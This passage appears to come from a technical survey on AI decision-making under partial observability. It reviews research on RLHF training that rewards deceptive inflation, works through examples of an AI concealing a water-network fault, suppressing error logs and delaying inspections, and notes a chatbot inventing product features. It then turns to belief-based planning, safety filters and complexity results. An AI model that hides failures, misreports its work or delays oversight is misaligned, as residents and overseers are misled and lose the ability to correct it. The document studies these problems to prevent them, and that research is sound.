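Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A person compares two examples of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one, and the AI learns to behave in ways that people would pick. In the model, the AI sees the full state at every step, while the person sees only a sequence of observations. She forms a belief about the states behind it and works out the return, or total discounted reward, that she expects. If two sequences o and o′ have expected returns g and g′, she prefers o with probability

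1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − g′)))

where β measures how reliably she picks the one that looks better.

Standard RLHF does not account for the difference between what happened and what the person saw. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, an AI given unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return of each sequence, up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, rather than the one with the highest average true return, J.

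Two quantities describe the gap. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Averaging them over the sequences that a policy produces gives E⁺ and E⁻. Lang and colleagues then define two faults that a policy can have relative to a reference policy:

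- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week with her advisor and spends all of it proving how hard she worked. The advisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by appearance but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not by appearance. If observations are deterministic, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The reason is short. For any policy,

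J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The first policy has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so the left side is larger for that policy. The right side must be larger too, so the policy must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

The water example shows both at once:

| Choice | True welfare | Reported welfare | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
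| Conceal the fault | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Concealment is clearly deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, although the AI justifies nothing to anyone. The underestimation error disappears only because the AI no longer does the repair that people undervalued. The theorem therefore describes errors more reliably than it describes what the AI is doing. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, and training can favour concealment just because people rate it highly.

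The problem disappears in the special case where the person knows exactly which policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly about its effects. Her errors then cancel on average, and J_obs equals J. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. A population would have to know the AI's policy in detail and revise its beliefs every time the policy changed.

### Why suspicion is not enough

People could protect themselves by being less trusting. Lang and colleagues test this in an example where an AI installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The person sees only a log, and the AI can suppress error messages so that a failed installation doesn't show up there. The total return is 11 if the installation succeeds, 1 if the AI stops after installing the drivers, −4 after a visible failure and −5 after a hidden one.

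Suppose the log does not mention CUDA. The person assigns probability p to the AI having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it having stopped after the drivers. She therefore values a hidden failure at 1 − 6p on average and an open failure at −4, so hiding looks better to her whenever p is below 5/6. Even someone who is 80 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure would train the AI to hide failures.

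Greater suspicion fixes this only if the installation is worth attempting. If it succeeds one time in ten, the AI should stop after the drivers, which gives a return of 1. But a person with p = 0.9 would rate the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly gives −2.5 on average, so the AI makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that for any chance of success between zero and one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

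The same happens with the water network. The AI no longer gains by concealing a fault if residents who see nothing unusual put the chance of a hidden fault above 60 percent. Suppose they put it at 65 percent. If the network is sound, true welfare without roadworks is 0.9, but residents report only 0.575. The AI can raise the report to 0.6 by digging up the streets unnecessarily, which lowers true welfare to 0.7.

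### Modelling what assessors believe

An AI could work out what people must have believed when they gave their reports, instead of taking the reports at face value. Lang and colleagues ask how much the AI could learn about the true returns if it knew those beliefs exactly.

Residents who see nothing unusual report 0.8, and the AI knows that they put the chance of a hidden fault at 20 percent. Their utilities could be 0.9 for a sound network and 0.4 for a faulty one. But they would also report 0.8 if they rated both at 0.8, and then concealment would do them no harm. The AI cannot tell the two cases apart, however many identical reports it receives.

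Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the comparisons leave undetermined. It consists of every change to the returns that some reward function could produce and whose expected value is zero under the person's belief, whatever she observes. Comparisons determine the true returns up to a constant exactly when the only such change is zero. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. The feedback is therefore compatible with an arbitrarily high reward for succeeding with errors suppressed, and an AI that adopted such a reward would go on hiding failures.

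Showing people different information can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second group of residents reads a report that raises their estimate of a hidden fault to 50 percent, and they then rate the undisturbed city at 0.65. Let x be the utility of a sound network and y that of a faulty one. The AI now has two equations:

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.65

Their only solution is x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, so the AI learns that residents would mind the hidden fault.

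In practice the AI would have only approximate estimates of people's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error about beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of the resulting error depends on how much the beliefs differ between observations. If the AI estimates that the first group puts the chance of a fault at 21 percent instead of 20, its estimate of y is off by about 0.01. But if the report had raised the second group's estimate only to 25 percent, the same mistake would put the AI's estimate of y off by about 0.09.

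Lang and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. They used the CUDA example and a second one, in which a successful installation leaves no message unless the AI produces a long log that the person dislikes. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four test cases. A version that used the person's true beliefs chose the right policy in three. In the fourth, it hid errors because the feedback was still ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse results than ignoring the problem. Knowing what people believe is therefore useful only with evidence that distinguishes the states they confuse.

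Because nobody could write down a citizen's probability for every possible future of a country, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe her beliefs in terms of features, such as safe water or low bills. They assume that she thinks in these terms and values an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. Her belief is then a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present. The AI can recover her values without ambiguity if her beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

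The AI would still need to know which features she uses. Lang and Forré prove that an inexact model is enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI systems, a proposal they call preliminary. For a society, the model would have to cover groups of people who read the same summary but form different beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, in which the learning system cannot observe the state.

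### When a helpful AI withholds information

The AI in the water example hides the fault because it maximizes reports. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI that maximizes a person's actual utility would ever hide anything from her. In an assistance game, a person and an AI have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from her behaviour. In the partially observable version, each may also see things the other does not.

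An action counts as observation interference if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it, perhaps with added randomness, without knowing the state. By this definition, leaving the water fault in place is not interference, because fixing it would have a different effect on the world, but suppressing the test results afterwards would be interference.

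An assistant with this objective often has good reason to reveal failures. In one example, it can install software with or without a log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that yields 1 if the software works and −2 if not. Without a log, she should not run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the software works, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant turns the log on. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person observes everything the AI knows, the two always have a best joint strategy without interference.

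They find three situations in which a helpful AI may interfere:

- The AI has private information. A person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the AI knows which are compatible with her other software. If it cannot tell her, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from her list.
- The AI needs to learn what the person wants. She strongly prefers one type of computer to another, but both machines on offer are of the same type. The AI makes one of them look like the other type, observes her choice and uses what it learns when it later chooses for her.
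- The person makes mistakes. A short summary tells her which of two options is better, and a long manual also tells her by how much. She may choose better with the summary.

The third case depends on how people make errors. In the example, the worse option is always worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person's chance of choosing correctly rises with the difference in value she perceives. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, so her average utility is 3.86. With the summary, she always perceives a difference of 4, and her average utility is 3.93.

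The first case is benign, and a person who knows the AI's rule gains information, since she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that at least one of the best joint strategies avoids interference if one judges the AI's whole policy instead of single actions. The third case is benign if the summary is accurate. The second is harder to defend. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But in the second case the AI learns the person's preference only if she believes the false choice is real, so this defence does not apply. If the person and the AI could communicate freely with each other, the filtered list and the false choice would be unnecessary, but the simplified summary would still be needed.

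They also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person saw the first number for every product, the AI saw the second for some of them, and the AI could hide products from her. When the AI had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it could usefully hide. When the person chose almost at random, the AI's best policy was to hide four of the five products, in effect choosing for her.

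In all these cases, the AI and the person have the same goal. A government AI that maximized people's actual utilities, and treated their reports only as evidence about those utilities, would repair the water network. But it would also have reason to simplify what citizens see, and they could not easily tell whether it was doing so for their benefit.

### Many assessors who each see something different

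The results of Lang and colleagues, Lang and Forré, and Emmons and colleagues all concern one person. In a group, some people will know things that others do not. Suppose a share k of residents learns about the water fault. They rate concealment at 0.4 and repair at 0.7, while everyone else still rates them at 0.8 and 0.6. The average favours repair only if k is above 40 percent. Below that share, an AI that follows the average conceals the fault, even though the residents who know about it prefer repair.

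Averaging people's ratings can even discard information that they hold collectively. Suppose each household has a 2 percent chance of seeing discoloured water if the network is sound and a 4 percent chance if it is faulty. One household learns little from its own tap, since its estimate of a fault rises from 20 to 33 percent if the water is discoloured and falls to just below 20 percent if it isn't. Among 1,000 households with a faulty network, about 40 see discoloured water, and the average rating of the undisturbed city drops only from 0.800 to 0.799. But anyone who counted those 40 households would be more than 99 percent sure of a fault. The AI should therefore ask people what they have seen before it asks how they rate the result.

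Accurate beliefs are not always enough either. Suppose a policy will give one of two people a utility of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and neither knows who will get which. Both correctly report an expected utility of 0.5. At q = 1, welfare is 0.5 either way. At q = 0, the AI calculates welfare of 0.5 from the reports, but actual welfare is 0.3 either way. For any q below 1, the AI can miss inequality that people do not yet know about, even when their reports are honest and accurate, because each person averages over being the winner and the loser. To avoid this, the AI needs everyone's utility in each possible state and must apply the welfare function before averaging over states.

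More information can also do harm when people's interests differ. Suppose the same two people can agree in advance to share the gains and losses, which would give each of them 0.6. Both prefer this to an expected 0.5, but only while neither knows who will win. If the AI publishes its forecast before they agree, the winner refuses to share and average welfare drops to 0.5. In Emmons and colleagues' model, the best joint strategy never gets worse when the person receives more information, because everyone has the same goal. Members of a society do not all have the same goal, and Emmons and colleagues leave the case of several people to future work.

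### Informing assessors before they judge

If residents knew about the fault, they would report 0.7 for repair and 0.4 for concealment, and the AI would choose correctly. Not everyone needs to be informed. If utilities differ between residents but have these averages, about 100 randomly chosen, fully informed assessors would rate repair higher on average with a probability of at least 95 percent. Their reports are more useful here than those of ten million uninformed people. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on full observation with many that are easier to obtain, and the AI could use the informed group to estimate how far off everyone else's reports are.

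The remedy depends on who informs the assessors. An AI that maximizes reports has no reason to mention the fault in its own summary, so the information has to come from engineers or auditors who can inspect the network independently. If only the AI knows about the fault, people have to learn the truth by questioning it, and Lang and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a way to make sure an AI reveals what it knows.

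People can also have full access to information without understanding it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof, which a person can read all of without knowing whether it is correct. A forecast for an entire economy is at least as hard to judge. A good summary may therefore serve assessors better than complete records, as in the manual example, but then they have to trust whoever decided what to leave out.

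### Asking people only about their own lives

The AI could instead ask each person to rate only her own predicted circumstances, such as her income, health and commute. She would not have to understand the whole country, and she knows more about her own life than about anyone else's.

Leaving out people's concern for others does not always change the measure of welfare. Suppose 80 percent of everyone's utility comes from their own circumstances and 20 percent from how well people are doing on average. At q = 1, leaving out the second part does not change welfare, because adding the average to everyone's utility in this proportion leaves the average the same. At other values of q the result generally changes, since concern for others makes utilities more equal. At any q, the AI misses whatever people value that affects nobody's circumstances, such as the survival of a remote forest or the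 fairness of a trial.

However, a personal question does not reveal a hidden harm. A resident cannot see the contamination in her own glass, so she will rate her life at 0.8 if the description mentions only running water. The description therefore has to include the contamination. This separates values from facts, because residents judge how bad contaminated water would be for them and the world model has to predict whether they will get it. The assessors are no longer uncertain about the state, but the guarantee now depends entirely on the AI's information about the network.

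### Judging after the outcome

People could also wait until the consequences of a decision are visible before they judge it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot had access to the features of three options, and the customer had to rely on its advice. In the shopping test, a customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

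When training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and true utility rose together. A larger language model played the customers during training, so these results show mainly that the mechanism works. Liang and colleagues also report that training with simulated outcomes improved both utility and satisfaction in a study with human users.

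Simulated outcomes help even if the AI's own world model produces them, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The world model may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make the simulated outcome look better by exaggerating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's assessors already judge simulated outcomes, so their formal model has part of this protection. The protection fails in the water example because the part of the outcome that the residents see does not include the fault.

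A real outcome will eventually reveal the fault, but it may take too long. Suppose the truth about either choice comes out after t years, and residents then report 0.4 for concealment or 0.7 for repair. If the AI foresees this and maximizes discounted reports with γ = 0.9, the apparent value is 8 − 4 × 0.9^t for concealment and 6 + 0.9^t for repair. The AI repairs the fault if the truth comes out within eight years and conceals it if that takes nine years or longer.

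Regular inspections could reveal the fault sooner, but the AI would gain from delaying them. If inspectors would normally find the fault after eight years, a one-year delay is enough to make concealment look better than repair. The AI must therefore have no control over the inspectors' budget, schedule or access to the network. Earlier discovery helps the residents only if someone can still repair the pipes.

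## Planning when the AI cannot see the whole state

In the water example, the AI knew about the fault but the residents did not. A real AI could easily be unaware of it too. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner could not then start its calculation, because it needs the current social state as an input.

### From hidden states to beliefs

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a signal model to an ordinary decision process. After action a leads to state s′, the AI receives a signal o, such as a test result or a survey, with probability Z(o | a, s′). It never receives the state itself, so it has to choose each action from its full history of actions and signals.

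The history grows every year, but the AI can replace it with a belief, b(s), the probability of each state given everything it has observed so far. After each action and signal, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The sum over all current states s is the forecast before the signal arrives. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to states in which the signal was likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the signal makes the new belief sum to one.

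Suppose the AI puts the chance of a hidden fault in the water network at 20 percent. Each year, a sound network has a 5 percent chance of developing a fault, so the forecast for next year is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 percent. A routine test raises an alarm in 70 percent of faulty networks and 10 percent of sound ones. After an alarm, the AI's belief in a fault rises to 0.168/0.244, or 69 percent. After a clean test, it falls to 0.072/0.756, or 9.5 percent.

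Before the test, the AI can calculate that next year's belief will be 69 percent with probability 0.244 and 9.5 percent with probability 0.756. These probabilities depend only on its current belief and its action, so beliefs satisfy the Markov property and can serve as the states of a new, fully observed decision process. The reward of an action at a belief is the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state.

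The AI may not need a full belief over every possible condition of a country, which would be enormous. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) defines an information state as any summary of the history that is enough to predict the next reward and the next summary. A belief always qualifies, and sometimes a much shorter summary does too. In one of the paper's examples, a machine's wear is hidden until someone inspects it, and the planner needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. The same two facts would be enough for a water network without routine tests.

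### The best policy with the same information

Berdoz and Wattenhofer compare their policy with the best possible policy in each state. The best policy can choose a different action in every state, which an AI cannot do if it cannot tell the states apart.

Suppose the economy is in a good or a bad state, each with probability 0.5, and the state is redrawn every year. Each state has a matching policy that gives welfare of 1 in that state and 0 in the other. A cautious policy gives 0.6 in both. The AI receives any signal about the state before it chooses a policy, and γ = 0.9.

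| What the AI observes | Best choice | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | The matching policy | 10 |
| A signal that is right 80 percent of the time | The policy the signal favours | 8 |
| Nothing | The cautious policy | 6 |

The AI therefore cannot keep a promise to come within 1 of the fully informed optimum, with or without the signal. More computing power or a better world model would not help, because the AI in this example already plans perfectly. It could keep the promise only if the signal were right at least 90 percent of the time. A signal that is right less than 60 percent of the time is useless, because the cautious policy does better than following it.

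The natural replacement compares the AI with the best policy that has the same information. For a belief b, the guarantee becomes

V^π(b) ≥ max V^π′(b) − ε

where V^π(b) is the expected total welfare of policy π at that belief, and the maximum covers every policy π′ that acts only on the AI's own history. An AI that receives no signals and always chooses the cautious policy satisfies this with ε = 0, although it gives up 4 of the 10 units of welfare that a fully informed AI would deliver. Anyone who relies on the new guarantee therefore also needs to know how much better the AI could do with better information. In the example, a signal with 80 percent accuracy is worth up to 0.2 a year.

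Information is more useful when the hidden state lasts. Suppose the state is drawn at random at the start and never changes. The AI still receives one signal a year with 80 percent accuracy, but it can now combine signals from different years. It follows the majority of its signals and chooses the cautious policy when they are tied. Total welfare is about 9.4, within 1 of the fully informed optimum. An AI that used only the latest signal would still get 8.

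### Planning by sampling beliefs

No published work appears to extend Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee to partial observation. An extension would first need a planning method with a proof for that setting. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planning rule adapts sparse sampling, an algorithm that Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) adapted to POMDPs in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*.

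The obvious adaptation fails when signals are measurements with many decimal places. It represents the AI's belief by a number of sampled states, called particles, and simulates a next state and a signal for each. It then groups the next states that produced the same signal and continues planning from each group. Because no two signals are the same, every group contains only one state, and the AI plans as if it will know the state for certain from next year on.

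An AI that plans this way won't give up any welfare to get information. Suppose the state is redrawn every year, and the only statistics available without a survey never repeat exactly and are unrelated to the state. The AI can order a survey that reduces welfare by 0.1 this year and provides a signal with 80 percent accuracy next year. The faulty planner values caution at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 without a survey and 9.5 with one, so it never orders a survey and gets a discounted total of 6. Ordering one every year would give 0.5 in the first year and 0.7 in each later year, for a discounted total of 6.8.

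Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg correct this by keeping all next states in every group. For each simulated signal, the algorithm weights every next state by the probability that it would have produced that signal. They prove that with enough particles the resulting policy comes within any chosen ε of the best policy for the starting belief. The proof assumes that the AI knows the true dynamics and signal model, that the process ends after a fixed number of steps, and that the AI updates its actual belief exactly.

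*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the method by treating a set of weighted particles as a single state in an ordinary decision process. The paper proves that, with high probability, the values in this process are close to those in the original POMDP. Planning algorithms for fully observed problems, including the sparse sampling algorithm that Berdoz and Wattenhofer modified, can then run on sets of particles. The time needed to simulate a step grows in proportion to the number of particles. In five simulated benchmark problems, a practical algorithm built this way performed about as well as other leading methods.

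The number of particles required does not depend directly on the number of states or signals, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer also ask of a computable policy. It does depend on how much more likely a sequence of states can become once the AI has seen the signals, and this can grow very quickly with the planning horizon. In the example with a redrawn state, each signal raises the probability of the matching state from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6. A horizon of 64 years includes 63 such steps, so the probability of a sequence can rise by a factor of 1.6⁶³, or about 7 trillion. For a tolerance of 1, the theorem of Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg then requires more than 10³⁴ particles in every belief. The number is this large because the proof is general; in this example the AI could plan perfectly without particles by following the latest signal. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg consider the algorithm practical only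 for toy problems.

### When the AI's models are wrong

The main attraction of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem is that it allows for an inaccurate world model, whereas both of these particle results assume an accurate one. An extension would have to allow for errors in both the dynamics and the signal model. Errors in the signal model can do damage even if the dynamics are correct.

Suppose the AI believes that the water test misses 10 percent of faults, but the test cannot detect the kind of fault the network may have. Faulty and sound networks then both test clean 90 percent of the time. Assume also that no new faults develop. After two clean tests, the AI's estimate of the chance of a fault falls from 20 percent to 0.3 percent, but the tests were uninformative, so the true chance is still 20 percent. The KL divergence in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem would not reflect this error, because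 it compares only the true and modelled probabilities of the next state, and those are the same.

The AI also cannot check its signal model using signals alone. If it has never learned which networks were faulty, a high rate of clean results could mean that most networks are sound or that the test misses most faults. Someone has to dig up some of the pipes to tell these two cases apart.

Subramanian and colleagues bound the loss from both kinds of error together. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1 each year, and the AI's summary of its history predicts each year's welfare to within 0.01 and the probability of any event concerning next year's summary to within half a percentage point. By their theorem for a fixed horizon without discounting, an AI that plans with this summary loses at most 0.65 out of 10 over ten years, and at most 21.4 out of 64 over 64 years. The loss is measured against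 the best policy that can use the entire history, which is the right benchmark for an extension. But the predictions have to be this accurate after every possible history, including the improbable ones on which the AI has the least evidence.

Because the AI repeatedly updates its belief with a faulty model, errors could build up over time. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a condition under which they do not. In the paper's setting, a system infers people's reward function from their comparisons of trajectories and estimates the hidden states with a model it learned from data.

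The condition uses two measures of overlap. The first, κ_P, is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of the next state from any two current states. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one. The second, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of the signals in any two states, and it is 1 if signals contain no information. The theorem applies if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

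The expected error in the belief is then at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error that the faulty model adds in a single step. At α = 0.5, for example, the expected error is at most twice that bound.

In the economy that is redrawn every year, κ_P is 1 and α is 0, so the condition holds easily. In the water network, κ_P is only 0.05, because a sound network stays sound with probability 0.95 and a faulty one stays faulty unless someone repairs it. The routine test has a κ_Φ of 0.4, so α = 0.95 × 2.8 = 2.66 and the theorem does not apply. It would apply only if κ_Φ were above 0.98, which would mean the test was almost useless.

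The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the AI's errors about the water network may stay limited without it. Suppose the test misses 30 percent of faults and the AI thinks it misses 10 percent. After a long series of clean tests, the AI's estimate of the chance of a fault settles at 0.7 percent, while the correct figure is 2.6 percent. The estimate is too low by a factor of about four, but it stops falling because new faults can develop each year.

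The paper traces how errors in belief affect the learned reward function. Of the three parts of the bound on the reward error, only one shrinks as people make more comparisons. The others come from the faulty model and from a technical correction that keeps the estimate stable. The analysis ends with the learned reward and leaves the choice of policy to future work, so it does not yet bound the loss in welfare. It also uses a single reward function for everyone, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem would need the utilities of many people. Each assessor's view of the predicted states may also be limited.

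### A safety test for every state the AI cannot rule out

The safety filter is harder to extend than the planning rule, because averaging over possible states can hide a disaster in one of them. In the earlier water example, the floor ω is 5 and the threshold is 6.5. Suppose leaving the network alone is worth 9 if it is sound and 4 if it is faulty, while repairing it is worth 7 in both cases.

If the AI puts the chance of a fault at 20 percent, leaving the network alone is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 on average, so it passes the filter. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of a safe policy applies to any current state, including the one with a fault, where leaving the network alone leads to a future worth 4. A filter that averages over the AI's belief therefore no longer enforces the original definition.

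A stricter filter would test the action separately in every state the AI cannot rule out. Leaving the network alone then fails, and repair passes. But because the network is probably sound, choosing repair lowers average welfare from 8 to 7. The AI does better if it can inspect first and repair only if it finds a fault. If the inspection lowers welfare by 0.1 and shows for certain whether there is a fault, this plan gives 8.9 in a sound network and 6.9 in a faulty one. It therefore passes in both states, and average welfare is 8.5.

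Testing each state separately still leaves a gap. The original definition assumes that the best policy takes over after the action, and the best policy may differ between states that the AI cannot tell apart. Take the economy whose state never changes, and suppose the AI receives no signals. In each state, some policy is worth 10, so every state passes a test with a floor of 7. But the AI does not know which policy to use. The cautious policy guarantees 6, and no other policy guarantees more. The test therefore has to find one policy, based only on the signals the AI will receive, that is good enough in all the possible states. In symbols, action a is safe at belief b if there is a policy π such that

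E[ V^π(s′) | s, a ] ≥ ω for every state s that the AI cannot rule out.

The inspection plan passes this test because "repair if the inspection finds a fault" is a single policy.

The AI still needs a rule for which states it can ignore. Bayes' rule rarely reduces a probability to exactly zero, so a filter that considers every state with a positive probability may block all actions. Suppose that each year the filter ignores states with a total probability of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, there is a 47 percent chance that the true state will be among the ignored ones at least once in 64 years. To keep that risk below 5 percent, the AI may ignore only about 0.08 percent a year. These figures also assume that its beliefs are correct. The AI that trusted the useless water test put the chance of a fault at 0.3 percent, so a cut-off of 1 percent would have excluded the fault, even though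 its true probability was 20 percent.

Some researchers study requirements that do not average over outcomes. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* considers plans that run forever under partial observation and never leave a set of desired states. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, ask for policies whose long-run average reward reaches a threshold with probability 1. Under the second requirement, success in some futures could not make up for ruin in others, although a long-run average allows any number of bad years at the start.

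### How hard the planning problem is

Even with perfect models, planning over beliefs is much harder than planning over states. A computer can find an optimal policy for a fully observed process in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists expect the hardest of those to take more than polynomial time.

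This result is about exact optimal policies in the worst case, so it does not imply that every POMDP is hard or that good approximations are always infeasible. Restricting the AI to policies with short descriptions makes the problem easier in theory, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is still complete for NP^PP, a class within PSPACE that contains problems thought to be intractable. Even calculating the expected reward of a given short policy is complete for PP, which the paper places between NP and PSPACE.

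Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy achieves a total reward above a given threshold. This holds with and without discounting. A later version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which an agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period and has only probabilistic information about the state.

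With discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether the best total exceeds a given threshold, because the two may be arbitrarily close. But an AI with a finite model can still approximate the best total to within any fixed margin. For example, with γ = 0.9 and yearly welfare between 0 and 1, everything after the 64th year contributes at most 0.012 to the total. The AI can therefore approximate the best total to within 0.012 by checking every possible plan for the first 64 years, though this may take a very long time. Madani and colleagues state that their results also apply to approximation problems, but this cannot include approximating a discounted total to within a fixed margin.

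The floor ω is a threshold of this kind, so no filter can permit exactly the safe actions in every POMDP. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter avoids this problem by requiring a margin and rejecting actions that are too close to the floor to decide. A margin does not help in the same way if the requirement concerns the chance of ever entering a ruined state, because later years are then not discounted and the AI cannot ignore the distant future. Madani and colleagues list such state-avoidance problems among those that no algorithm can decide in general.

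Planning becomes easier if signals are informative enough. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) assume that any two substantially different beliefs give substantially different probabilities for the next signal. For two states and a signal with accuracy p, the difference between the signal probabilities is 2p − 1 times the difference between the beliefs. This factor is 0.6 at 80 percent accuracy and zero at 50 percent, when the signal is a coin toss. If the factor is bounded away from zero, old signals quickly lose influence on the belief, whatever the dynamics are. The AI can then plan almost optimally using a short window of recent signals.

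The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n, where n is the size of the problem. This is far less than exponential but still very large, since for n equal to one million, n to the power log₂ n is about 10¹²⁰. Golowich and colleagues also show that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can do substantially better under their assumption.

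A society would probably not meet the assumption. If there are fewer possible signals than states, some different beliefs always lead to the same signal probabilities, and the factor is zero. A government's statistics summarize millions of lives in a limited set of figures, so many different social states produce the same statistics. Golowich and colleagues' condition requires informative signals, while the condition in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* favors less informative ones. In that paper, α rises as signals become more informative, because an AI with a wrong signal model is misled more by signals to which it gives more weight.

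### Whose prior the AI should start from

All these results assume that the AI has a starting belief, or prior. The prior matters less over time if the AI receives many informative signals, but it can determine every decision when signals are scarce. People often disagree about facts that nobody can observe directly, and a government AI has to start from somebody's view of them.

The guarantee depends on the choice of prior. In the economy whose state never changes, with no signals, suppose Ann is 80 percent sure that the state is good and Ben is 80 percent sure that it is bad. An AI with a prior of 50 percent chooses the cautious policy, which it correctly calculates to be optimal under that prior, with an expected value of 6. Ann expects 8 from the policy that suits the good state, and Ben expects 8 from the one that suits the bad state, so each thinks the AI falls short by 2. No policy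 is within 1 of the best by both Ann's and Ben's estimates.

The AI might combine everyone's beliefs into one probability distribution and everyone's utilities into one welfare function, then maximize expected welfare. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979) that this conflicts with unanimity. They require the group's beliefs to depend only on individual beliefs, and its values only on individual values. They also require the group to adopt any probability that everyone assigns to an event, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only rules for combining beliefs that meet these conditions adopt one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

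A simple case shows why a compromise between beliefs fails. Ann thinks the chance of a fault in the water network is 80 percent, and Ben thinks it is 20 percent. Under an insurance scheme, Ben transfers 0.5 units of utility to Ann if there is a fault, and she transfers 0.5 to him if there is not. Running the scheme reduces each person's utility by 0.1. Ann expects to gain 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and so does Ben, so both want it. An AI that averages their beliefs puts the chance of a fault at 50 percent. It calculates that each of them will lose 0.1 on average, so it rejects the scheme however it weights their utilities.

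The AI would face the same problem with any other belief between 20 and 80 percent, because one can adjust the two payoffs until both people break even under that belief. Adopting Ann's belief does not remove every conflict either. Suppose another plan gives her a certain gain of 0.01, while Ben gains 0.4 if there is no fault and loses 0.4 if there is one. Both favour the plan, but under Ann's belief Ben's expected loss is 0.24, so an AI that weights their utilities equally rejects it.

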